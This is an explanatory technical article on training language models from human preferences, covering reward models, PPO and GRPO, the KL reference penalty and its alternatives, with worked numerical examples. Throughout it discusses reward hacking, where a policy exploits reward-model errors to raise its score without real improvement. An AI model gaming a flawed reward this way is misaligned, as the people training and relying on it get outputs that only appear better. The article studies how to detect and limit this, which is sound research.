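# Reference-model penalties and their alternatives in aligning language models

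## How language models are trained on human preferences, and what can go wrong

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to write responses that people prefer. People compare the model's responses, a second model learns to predict which ones they choose, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the second model scores highly. The method became widely known after OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT.

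The second model is the weak point because its predictions contain errors, and training for high scores also favours responses that score highly by mistake. The standard protection is the reference penalty, which grows as the language model drifts away from the reference model, a fixed copy of itself taken before this stage of training began. The penalty uses extra memory, can hold back useful changes along with harmful ones, and does not address every way in which a training run fails. Researchers have therefore developed alternatives.

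### From demonstrations to a reward model

Training starts from a model that has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text from the web. Such a model continues the text it is given, so it does not reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of a model that follows a question about the capital of France with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning mostly fixes this by training the model on prompts paired with good responses, which it learns to imitate.

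Later work follows the pattern set by *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI built InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write demonstrations and judge outputs. The supervised stage of training used about 13,000 prompts.

Good demonstrations are expensive, and for qualities such as tone or tact there is no single correct response to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey written for statisticians, that it is often much easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an ideal one. So in the next stage, labellers compare responses. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, and a ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairs.

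A reward model turns these pairs into a score. It is usually a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, r, for a prompt and a finished response. To connect scores with choices, nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from the 1950s for paired contests:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way. A lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of three points 95%. Training then adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising, over all pairs,

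loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

The loss is 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the other, but 1.31 when it scores one point lower, and the correction is then stronger. Liu and colleagues note that when the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the text, minimizing this loss is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two responses' features.

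The probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score leaves them unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the scores until the demonstrations averaged zero. How good the scores are depends on the comparisons used to train the reward model. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and reward models trained on some labellers' comparisons predicted the choices of others with 69.6% accuracy. Most of the compared responses came from the supervised model, so once reinforcement learning changes how the language model writes, the reward model has to score text of a kind that labellers have seldom judged.

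### Reward, value and advantage

In the final stage, the language model writes responses to new prompts (31,000 of them for InstructGPT), the reward model scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely. Researchers call the language model at this stage the policy, meaning a rule that gives a probability to each possible next token, and so to each whole response. The reward model normally scores only the complete response, so the reward doesn't show which tokens raised or lowered it.

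Suppose the prompt is "What is the capital of Australia?" The policy writes "The capital is Canberra" 60% of the time, which receives a reward of 1, and "The capital is Sydney" 40% of the time, which receives a reward of 0. For simplicity, we count each word as a token.

The value of a partial response is the reward the policy would earn on average by finishing it. The value is 0.6 before the first word and stays at 0.6 after "The capital is", because both responses begin with those words. It rises to 1 after "Canberra" and falls to 0 after "Sydney". The advantage of a token is the value after it minus the value before it. "Canberra" has an advantage of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4, "Sydney" has 0 − 0.6 = −0.6, and the first three words each have zero.

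Reinforcement learning of this kind raises the log-probability of each sampled token in proportion to a weight. The raw reward can serve as the weight, but it makes the updates noisy. If the reward model scored the two responses 11 and 10 instead of 1 and 0, each update would strongly favor whichever responses were sampled, including the wrong one, and the direction of a small batch's update would depend mostly on which responses the policy happened to produce. Subtracting a baseline, an estimate of the expected reward, removes most of this noise. The average update stays the same as long as the baseline does not depend on the token the policy is about to choose. This is because the probabilities of all possible next tokens sum to one, so changing every token's weight by the same amount has no effect on average.

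### PPO and GRPO

Where the baseline comes from is the main difference between the two algorithms that dominate the field.

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues developed proximal policy optimisation (PPO) on simulated robots and Atari games, and introduced it in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). PPO trains a second network alongside the policy, called the value model or critic, which takes a partial response and predicts the eventual reward. The critic makes a prediction at every token and is trained by regression to bring those predictions closer to the rewards that followed. It is easy to confuse with a reward model, since both turn text into a number. The reward model scores finished responses and usually stays fixed during this stage, whereas the critic predicts how well the current policy will finish a response, so the correct predictions change whenever the policy does.

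With a critic, each token gets its own advantage. One way to compute it is to subtract the predicted value before the token from the predicted value after it. In the Canberra example, that gives 0, 0, 0 and 0.4. Another way is to subtract the predicted value before the token from the final reward, which gives 0.4 for all four words. The second calculation is noisier, since "The" gets credit on some runs and blame on others, which average out to zero only over many runs. The first is less noisy but is affected by errors in the critic's prediction after the token. PPO blends the two using a setting called λ, where λ = 0 gives the first and λ = 1 gives the second.

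Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) does not use a critic. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek that introduced it, omits the critic because it is typically about as large as the policy and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last token receives a score. GRPO instead samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline. Four responses with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1 have a baseline of 0.5, so the good ones are 0.5 above it and the bad ones 0.5 below. The algorithm then divides these differences by the group's standard deviation, here also 0.5, to get advantages of +1 and −1. DeepSeek used groups of 64. A similar method, RLOO (for "leave one out"), averages only the other responses in the group, so the first of the four would have a baseline of 1/3 and an advantage of 2/3.

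GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage. This hardly matters for a four-word answer, but when a long mathematical derivation goes wrong near the end, GRPO discourages the correct early steps as much as the error. *Bringing Value Models Back* (Shan, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to argue for critics. GRPO also gets no training signal from a group whose rewards are all equal, because every advantage is zero.

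Against this stands the cost of PPO, which in its usual form for language models keeps four models in memory:

| Model | What it does | Changes during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Writes the responses | Yes |
| Critic | Predicts the eventual reward from each partial response | Yes |
| Reward model | Scores finished responses | No |
| Reference model | Supplies the probabilities that the reference penalty needs | No |

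Ouyang and colleagues used reward models of 6 billion parameters even for a policy of 175 billion, both to save compute and because they had found that training reward models at the larger size could be unstable. They initialized the critic from the reward model. GRPO removes the critic. A verifiable reward, meaning an automatic check such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, can replace the reward model, and dropping the reference penalty removes the reference model. Several alternatives to the penalty are appealing partly because they need fewer models.

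### Three failures and their usual remedies

Training runs go wrong in several ways that look alike, because in each case the quality of the responses stalls or falls. These failures have different causes and need different fixes.

One cause is that the policy exploits errors in the reward. The score keeps rising while quality by the intended standard does not, which researchers call reward hacking or over-optimisation. Human labellers cannot judge every response in a training run, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) used a "gold" reward model in their place to measure the effect. A proxy reward model was trained on the gold model's labels, the policy was trained against the proxy, and the gold model then scored the policy's responses. The gold score first rose roughly with the square root of the policy's KL divergence from its starting point (a standard measure of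 how far one probability distribution is from another), and then fell.

How far a policy can safely move depends on how much preference data was used to train the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Once K exceeds roughly log M, further movement brings no more real improvement and risks a decline. Because the limit is logarithmic, ten times as many comparisons add only about 2.3 to the useful divergence. The derivation assumes independent, normally distributed rewards, but the formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in tests with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, much smaller proxies and up to 300,000 comparisons. These tests optimised by picking the best of N responses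 and by reweighting responses towards high scores, so the limit does not appear to be specific to PPO.

The usual remedy for reward exploitation is the reference penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount that grows as the policy diverges from the reference model. Ouyang and colleagues added it for this purpose. The evidence that it does more than slow this divergence is weaker than its popularity suggests. In the experiments in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, the penalty let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given divergence, but not a measurably higher gold score.

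Even with a perfect reward, a run can also fail if a single update moves the policy too far. The advantages come from responses that the policy wrote before the update, so they are a fair guide only to small changes. But generating responses takes a lot of compute, which makes it tempting to take many optimisation steps on the same batch. Schulman and colleagues found that doing this without a restriction often led to "destructively large policy updates". On seven simulated robot tasks, scaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best run scores 1, training with no restriction averaged −0.39. That is worse than not training at all, though a single task made the average negative. With PPO's clipping, which removes the incentive to change a token's probability by more than a set proportion, the average was 0.82. Overly large updates can harm language models in the same way, but these scores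 come from tiny networks controlling robots and don't predict the size of the effect.

The remedy here is to limit how much the policy can change in a single update, which is how *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models* (2026) describes PPO's constraint. The limit measures distance from the policy's own recent version, which changes during training, so it is not a weaker form of reference penalty. In one of Schulman and colleagues' robot tasks, an update shifted the policy by a KL divergence of about 0.02. Hundreds of updates of that size, each well within the limit, can move a policy far from its starting point and into outputs that its reward model scores incorrectly. Update limits and reference penalties are easier to confuse because Schulman and colleagues also tried a KL penalty in place of clipping, but that penalty measured distance from the previous policy, not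 from a fixed starting point.

The remaining failure is in the critic, whose estimates may be wrong or out of date. To isolate the problem, Shan and colleagues froze an 8-billion-parameter policy and trained critics of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict its success on mathematics problems, with ten runs at each size. The larger critics were hardly more accurate than the smaller ones, and results at every size varied sharply with the random seed. In real training, the policy also changes, so the critic can fall behind. If the policy in the example learns to answer "Canberra" 90% of the time while the critic still predicts 0.6, a correct answer gets an advantage of 0.4 instead of 0.1, and a wrong one gets −0.6 instead of −0.9. Training then reinforces correct answers too strongly and discourages wrong ones too weakly.

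The remedy is to estimate values better, by training the critic before the policy, giving it information about the policy it is evaluating, or replacing it with a group average. Better estimates do not fix a flawed reward. If a reward model overrates long answers, a perfect critic will predict the inflated scores, and the advantages will reliably favor the tokens that make answers longer. Shan and colleagues call value estimates resistant to reward hacking because a baseline does not change the objective in expectation. That is correct, except that a critic's errors can bias the update when λ is below 1. The critic adds no new target for the policy to exploit, but the policy can still exploit flaws in the reward model.

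Because the remedies act on different parts of the algorithm, a method can change one and keep the others. InstructGPT had a reference penalty, PPO's clipping and a critic. DeepSeekMath replaced the critic with a group average and kept both the clipping and the penalty. *AgentMath* (2025), which trains a model to solve mathematics problems with the help of tools, keeps the group average but loosens the clipping, to help the policy learn from unlikely tokens, and omits the penalty, to leave the policy freer to explore. A comparison between its recipe and the original GRPO would therefore test two changes at once. According to Lambert, many projects that adapted RLHF code to train reasoning models on verifiable rewards have also switched the penalty off.

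## The penalty for moving away from a reference model

With a reference penalty, training no longer maximises reward alone. For each prompt it maximises

E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where E[r(y)] is the average reward of the policy's responses y, π is the policy, π_ref is the reference model and β is the penalty strength. The KL divergence is itself an average over the policy's responses, in this case of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)). A response that the policy writes ten times as often as the reference model would contributes log 10, or about 2.3. The optimiser estimates the average from sampled responses, so in effect each response earns r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) instead of r(y).

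### The optimal policy

A short calculation gives the policy that scores best on this objective. Define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. With this expression in place of r(y), the reference probabilities cancel and the objective becomes

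β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*).

Only the second term depends on the policy. Its KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the policy equals π*, so π* is the best policy. The probabilities under π* are the reference model's, each multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled to sum to 1. Methods that learn directly from preference pairs start from the same formula.

Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model gives a short answer 70% of the time, a medium one 29% and a long one 1%, and their rewards are 0, 1 and 3. At β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.7 and 20. At β = 0.5, they are 1, 7.4 and 403.

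| | Short | Medium | Long | Average reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Optimum at β = 1 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.59 | 2.07 | 2.21 |
| Optimum at β = 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 2.98 | 4.51 |

If the reference model gave the long answer a probability of zero, no reward could make it appear, because zero times any multiplier is zero. The penalty for writing it even once in a million responses would be infinite. Language models give every token at least a tiny probability, so true zeros don't normally arise, but very small probabilities have a similar effect in practice. A response with a reference probability of 10⁻²⁰ needs a reward lead of about 46β to become as likely as one that the reference model almost always writes. And since the policy learns only from responses it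 samples, it would probably never encounter that response.

### Where the penalty came from

The idea is older than RLHF for language models. In *Sequence Tutor* (2017), Jaques, Gu and colleagues used "KL-control" to fine-tune models that generate sequences without letting them drift far from what they had already learned. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues brought the penalty to language models trained on human preferences. As the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* explains, they chose a target divergence and adjusted β by up to 2% at a time, raising it when the policy was too far from the reference model and lowering it when the policy was too close. Runs with different random seeds then ended at about the same divergence, which made them easier to compare. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty in 2020 to train models that summarise text. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) credits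 them with proposing it as a guard against reward hacking.

The penalty is meant to keep the reward model accurate, since that model is least reliable on text unlike the reference model's. It is also meant to preserve abilities the policy already had that the reward may not measure, such as writing grammatical sentences. Liu and colleagues add that the penalty helps to stabilise training when the reward is noisy.

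### Over-optimisation with and without the penalty

The example also shows how the penalty can limit the harm from a flawed reward. Suppose the long answer is mistakenly scored 3 when it is worth 0. The average real quality is then 0.29 for the reference model, 0.47 at β = 1, 0.31 at β = 0.5 and 0.01 at β = 0.25, while the measured reward rises throughout. A well-chosen β keeps the policy near the peak in real quality. But the formula contains only rewards and reference probabilities, so it gives the same policy whether or not the score of 3 is correct.

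Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall in real models in 2022, with the gold-model experiments of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from about 90,000 of its labels. When PPO trained a policy of 1.2 billion parameters against a proxy, the gold score followed

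gold score = d · (a − b log d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy and a and b are fitted constants. Larger proxies had a smaller b, which means a higher peak that comes later. A larger policy did not over-optimise sooner, since policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence. More comparisons also helped, but the researchers found no clean law for the amount of data, a gap that the formula from Aouad and colleagues has since addressed.

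Most of these runs had no reference penalty. When the researchers added one, it acted much like ending the run early. The gold score levelled off sooner but was no higher at a given divergence. They warned that this finding might be sensitive to the training settings. They also noticed that PPO's limit on each update, which indirectly slows the drift from the starting point, seemed to cause less over-optimisation than the explicit penalty, but they could not explain why.

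*Correlated Proxies* looks more favourable to the penalty. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a language model against a small reward model and used a larger one to measure true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37. Training without a penalty lowered this to 9.16, while training with a KL penalty raised it to 16.81. These are medians over five runs, at the penalty strength that worked best. The two findings are compatible, because an unpenalised policy can move far past the peak, while a penalised one settles before it gets that far. The results table includes no unpenalised run that was stopped early, so it does not show whether the penalty offers any benefit that stopping at the right time would not.

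In practice, β and the stopping point are hard to choose because nobody has a gold model for real human preferences. A penalty in the objective also does not remove the decline. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that learn from preference pairs and build the penalty into their loss. Their win rates, judged by GPT-4, rose and fell along the same curve that Gao and his co-authors fitted for PPO.

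### Reward errors with heavy tails

Gao and colleagues show that if a reward model's errors are independent of quality and both are normally distributed, a higher proxy reward always means higher expected quality. When errors and quality have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward raises expected quality by half a point. The gold score fell in their experiments, so the errors must have been of another kind.

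*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out which kinds of reward error a KL penalty can handle. It treats the reward as real quality plus an error, and finds that the penalty's effectiveness depends heavily on how often enormous errors occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential. When the errors are heavy-tailed and quality is not, some policies earn an arbitrarily high average reward at a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero, even though their responses are no better than the reference model's.

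Suppose that the reference model's chance of earning a reward above t is 1/t³, so a reward above 1,000 has a one-in-a-billion chance. A policy that raises this chance to 1%, and otherwise copies the reference model, gains at least 10 points of average reward. Its KL divergence is only about 0.15, because the 1% is multiplied by the logarithm of a ten-million-fold increase, which is about 16. A policy that instead earns rewards above a million 1 time in 100,000 also gains at least 10 points, with a divergence of only 0.0003. With an exponential tail, where the chance of a reward above t is e⁻ᵗ, both policies would have a divergence of about 10. With the heavy 1/t³ tail, Z is infinite for every β, so the formula for the optimum no longer describes any policy.

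Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and quality has no upper limit, then real quality grows without bound as β shrinks. When errors and quality are both normally distributed, the optimal policy improves average quality by the variance of quality divided by β. This is an odd defence of the penalty, since weakening it in that setting only improves quality.

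To find out which case applies, they examined two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. They used each model to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used the larger one to score 16,000 responses written by a chat model. Most of the scores looked roughly normally distributed, though the larger model's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that used the best of these 1% of the time would gain less than 0.03 points of reward at a divergence of more than 13. This suggests that the catastrophic case did not apply to these two models, although the search covered only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences.

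If reward models have light tails, something else must explain the decline that Gao and his co-authors measured. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality. For example, a reward model might judge very good and very bad responses perfectly but make large random errors on ordinary ones. Even if its errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, the highest scores go almost entirely to ordinary responses with large positive errors, so training for ever higher scores stops improving quality.

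The theorem about heavy tails shows that bad low-divergence policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that reward and divergence would both grow under a constant β. They are more worried about runs that hold the divergence at a target, as Ziegler's did, because the policy can still gain reward at a fixed divergence by making its exploits more extreme. A bounded reward, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, rules out the heavy-tailed case. However, bounding can introduce its own errors. For example, a stock-trading agent with capped rewards would have no incentive to avoid huge losses.

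### Chi-squared penalties

One option is a penalty that grows faster than the KL divergence. In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue for the chi-squared divergence. Up to constants, this is the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over the policy's responses, whereas the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of that ratio. In the heavy-tailed example, the policy that favored rewards above 1,000 had a KL divergence of only 0.15, but its average ratio was about 100,000.

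The average ratio is useful because it limits how much a reward model's accuracy can deteriorate:

average error on the policy's responses ≤ √(average ratio × mean squared error on the reference model's responses).

This is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, and it holds no matter how the errors relate to quality. If the reward model is typically off by 0.5 on the reference model's responses and the average ratio is 4, the average error on the policy's responses is at most 1. The inequality also covers heavy-tailed errors, but only if their variance is finite.

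Huang and colleagues propose χPO, a method whose penalty is the sum of the chi-squared and KL divergences. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the optimum under KL alone can multiply a response's probability by up to roughly exp(R/β). Adding the chi-squared term lowers this limit to roughly 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the limit falls from about 22,000 to 11. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the combined penalty gives probabilities of 0.46, 0.49 and 0.05, while KL alone gives 0.10, 0.31 and 0.59. Using a steeper penalty means assuming that high scores on rare responses are usually errors. If the long answer's high score is a mistake, the combined penalty raises average real quality from 0.31 to 0.49, but if the score is correct, it lowers the average from 2.07 to 0.63.

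Huang and colleagues prove that with n comparisons, χPO falls short of any alternative policy by at most an amount proportional to √(C/n), where C is that alternative's average ratio. Given enough comparisons, χPO therefore performs nearly as well as any policy that the data covers well. The corresponding guarantee for DPO, the standard method for learning from preference pairs, depends on the worst-covered policy that the model could represent.

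The result assumes that preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model, that rewards are bounded, and that the network can represent the optimal policy. The bound contains a factor of exp(2R), about 400 for R = 3, which the researchers attribute to the Bradley-Terry model and find in all earlier work. The best β depends on quantities not known in advance, and the researchers see no clear way to choose it from data.

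Laidlaw and colleagues reach a similar recommendation without assuming anything about how people compare responses. They require only that the proxy reward has a positive correlation ρ with true reward on the starting policy's behaviour. They then show that

gain in true reward ≥ (1/ρ) × [gain in proxy reward − √((1 − ρ²) × χ²)],

with both gains in standard deviations and χ² for the chi-squared divergence from the starting policy. A positive right-hand side guarantees a real improvement, but nothing guarantees that training can make it positive. The formula also suggests how strong the penalty should be. It needs no penalty at ρ = 1 and a coefficient of 0.6 standard deviations of proxy reward at ρ = 0.8. In practice ρ has to come from an estimate, since true reward is unknown.

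In their language-model experiment, the chi-squared penalty reached a true reward of 16.94, against 16.81 for KL. The gap is smaller than the KL runs' standard deviation of 0.27. The chi-squared runs varied less, with a standard deviation of 0.07, and did well over a wider range of penalty strengths. The wider range matters more than the difference at the best setting, because a real training run has no true reward to tune against.

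What a penalty compares can matter more than whether it uses KL or chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a policy to give insulin to simulated diabetes patients, where small changes in each dose added up to very different blood sugar levels. With either divergence, penalizing changes in the choice of dose did not improve on the starting policy. Penalizing changes in the situations the patients ended up in raised true reward from about −73,000 to between −47,000 and −59,000, and the best KL result was close to the best chi-squared one. The two kinds of comparison are equivalent for a model that writes a single response, but they differ for agents that use tools or hold long conversations, where small changes in wording can lead to very different outcomes.

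### Loss of diversity

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's responses more alike, and the usual view is that the reference penalty counteracts this. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) offers a proof that if the reference model gives every response some probability, the optimal policy under this penalty does too, and therefore cannot collapse onto a few responses.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same formula. Their paper, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, compares the optimal probabilities of two responses, y₁ and y₂. Z cancels, which leaves

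log(π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)) = log(π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)) + (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β.

If the reference model assigns two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.001, a common setting, the optimal policy makes the higher-reward response e¹⁰⁰ times as likely as the other, a factor of more than 10⁴³. The lower-reward response keeps a nonzero probability, as the proof requires, but in practice it will never be sampled.

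When two responses earn the same reward, the last term disappears and their relative probabilities stay the same as in the reference model, whatever the value of β. Such ties are normal with verifiable rewards, where every correct answer earns 1. If the medium and long answers in the earlier example were both correct, the medium one would stay 29 times as likely as the long one. Weakening the penalty to encourage unusual solutions would not change this ratio, and neither would reversing the direction of the KL divergence.

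Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Choice of Divergence*, disagree on that last point. They start from the common observation that training with verifiable rewards often makes a model's first attempt more accurate while lowering the chance that any of several attempts succeeds. They think the divergence used in the penalty is key to this problem and has been neglected. GX-Chen and colleagues think the reward differences, the reference probabilities and β matter more.

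GX-Chen and colleagues tested the effect by training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer with a random choice of 1 or 2, with equal reward for either. All but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty ended up giving only one answer, in most cases 1, which the starting model already preferred. Their formula predicts less collapse than this, because the optimal policy would keep the starting model's mix of 1s and 2s. Unless that mix was already extreme, something in the training process must have pushed the runs further. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising average reward creates the pressure to collapse, while the KL penalty only opposes it. It proposes dividing each outcome's reward by its current probability, so that rare successes count for more.

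The remedy from GX-Chen and colleagues, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), also changes the reward. Among the sampled responses that score above a threshold, it picks the one with the highest probability under the reference model as an anchor, z. It then gives every other response y above the threshold the anchor's reward plus β log(π_ref(z)/π_ref(y)). This bonus exactly cancels the difference in reference probability, so all the responses above the threshold are equally likely at the optimum. With rewards of 0, 1 and 1 for the short, medium and long answers and β = 0.1, the ordinary optimum is 97% medium and 3% long. MARA adds a bonus of 0.34 to the long answer, which makes it as likely as the medium one.

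In the test with 1s and 2s, the model learned to give both answers about equally often in many runs with MARA. The results on open-ended chat were more mixed. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained with MARA scored 1.45 or 1.60 on a reward model not used in training, depending on the direction of the KL penalty, compared with 1.28 for RLOO and 1.32 for GRPO. The MARA model also varied its wording more and gave more distinct kinds of answer. But a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning was 0.19 with or without MARA, down from 0.22 before training. In drug design, MARA found 4% to 12% more high-scoring molecules, though in one test they covered fewer distinct types of structure.

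MARA also removes part of the protection that the reference model provides. If a reward model wrongly scores a strange response above the threshold, the bonus makes the policy favour it more, and stranger responses get larger bonuses. The higher scores on the separate reward model suggest that this did little damage in the chat experiment. The risk is smaller when the reward comes from an exact check.

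### Relaxing the penalty on critical tokens

The penalty can also stop a model from learning a new skill, because the ordinary version applies the same β to every token. Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied a case where only a few tokens need to change. They trained a small GPT-2 model to add numbers of up to seven digits, writing out each step, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. The only reward was 1 for a correct final answer. Most of the written steps work the same way for longer numbers, but at a few points the model has to process the extra digit and tends to skip it. An error on any of these critical tokens made the final answer wrong.

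The model was also less certain about these tokens than about the rest of its output. Vassoyan and colleagues therefore multiply the penalty at each token by cᵏ, where c is the reference model's certainty and k is a setting. Certainty runs from 0, when all next tokens are equally likely, to 1, when one token has all the probability. With k = 10, a token with a certainty of 0.8 receives about a tenth of the normal penalty. This lets the policy explore where the reference model is uncertain while keeping it close to that model elsewhere.

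With this change, the model learned eight-digit addition much better than with the ordinary penalty, and the advantage held over a wide range of k. Under the ordinary penalty, the probability of the right choice at the critical tokens often rose and then fell back to its starting value. The method depends on the reference model being uncertain where it is wrong. If it is confidently wrong, the penalty stays near full strength where the policy most needs to change. The experiment used one task, an 85-million-parameter model, and a reward that could not be exploited. With a flawed reward model, a weaker penalty on uncertain tokens would also make it easier for the policy to exploit the reward model's errors on those tokens.

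## How the penalty is estimated, and when its gradient is wrong

The KL divergence in the penalised objective is an average over every response the policy could write. The models in DeepSeek's report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) have a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which allows 128,000¹⁰⁰ different responses of 100 tokens. No computer can add up that many terms, so training programs estimate the divergence from the responses they sample.

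An estimate of the divergence can be right on average and still train the policy wrongly, because the optimiser uses only the gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the policy's weights. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, pointed out that several open-source projects and the published pseudocode for GRPO compute a gradient that is not the gradient of the intended penalty.

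### Three estimators

John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, compared three estimators in a blog post in 2020. For a response y sampled from the policy, they are

k1 = log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

k2 = ½ [log(π(y)/π_ref(y))]²,

k3 = π_ref(y)/π(y) − 1 + log(π(y)/π_ref(y)).

The KL divergence is by definition the average of k1, so k1 is correct on average. But it is noisy, and it can be negative even though the divergence never is. k2 is never negative and varies less when the two models are close, but its average is not the KL divergence. k3 adds π_ref/π − 1 to k1, a term that averages zero over the policy's responses, so k3 is also correct on average. It is never negative and usually varies less than k1.

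Suppose the policy generates responses A and B equally often, while the reference model generates A 5% of the time and B 95%. The true divergence is 0.83.

| | Value for A | Value for B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 2.30 | −0.64 | 0.83 |
| k2 | 2.65 | 0.21 | 1.43 |
| k3 | 1.40 | 0.26 | 0.83 |

k3 loses its advantage when the policy rarely samples things that the reference model favours. Kezhao Liu, Jason Klein Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking KL Regularization in RLHF*, demonstrated this with two bell curves, drawing 10,000 samples from the much narrower one. Over four repeats, the standard deviation of k1 stayed close to 0.7, while that of k3 ranged from 1.5 to 26.7.

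### In the reward or in the loss

PPO, as OpenAI used it for InstructGPT, subtracts β·k1 from the reward and treats the result as a constant that weights the update. GRPO leaves the reward unchanged and adds β·k3 to the loss, so the gradient includes the derivative of k3 itself.

In both cases the penalty changes the log-probability of each sampled response in proportion to some coefficient. A positive coefficient makes the response less likely and a negative one makes it more likely. To find the correct coefficient, start from the definition, KL = Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π_ref(y)), and apply the product rule:

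∇KL = Σ ∇π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + Σ π(y) · ∇log π(y).

Since π(y) · ∇log π(y) equals ∇π(y), the second sum is the total change in all the probabilities. That total is zero, because probabilities always sum to one. Rewriting ∇π(y) in the first sum the same way gives

∇KL = E[log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) · ∇log π(y)].

The correct coefficient is therefore log(π/π_ref), which is the value of k1. Putting k1 in the reward applies exactly this coefficient.

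Putting k1 in the loss gives the wrong gradient. The reference model is fixed, so its probabilities drop out of the derivative of k1, leaving ∇log π(y) with a coefficient of 1 for every response. The average update is zero for the same reason that the second sum was, so the penalty adds only noise.

With k2 in the loss, the chain rule gives log(π/π_ref) · ∇log π(y). This is the correct gradient, even though k2 misestimates the divergence. It matches the gradient from using k1 in the reward, as long as the responses come from the current policy. Tang and Munos derived the same gradient a few months before Kezhao Liu and his co-authors presented this equivalence as new.

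With k3 in the loss, the coefficient is 1 − π_ref/π, the first-order approximation to log(π/π_ref), which is accurate when the two probabilities are nearly equal and poor otherwise.

| Policy's probability relative to the reference | Correct coefficient | k3 in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 10 times | 2.30 | 0.90 |
| 1.1 times | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| One tenth | −2.30 | −9 |
| One hundredth | −4.61 | −99 |

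k3's coefficient never exceeds 1, however much the policy overuses a response. This makes it weak against reward hacking, where the policy typically makes a once-rare response common. The coefficient grows without limit for responses that the policy has almost stopped producing, so sampling one by chance can cause a very large update.

Tang and Munos show that k3 in the loss follows the gradient of a different divergence, KL(π_ref ‖ π), in which the two models have swapped places. Its optimal policy is also different:

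π(y) = β · π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The three-answer example from the previous section shows how much this can matter. At β = 1, the swapped penalty gives the long answer a probability of 0.62, against 0.12 under the ordinary one. If the long answer's high score is a mistake, average real quality is then only 0.14, which is worse than under the ordinary penalty (0.47) or with no training at all (0.29).

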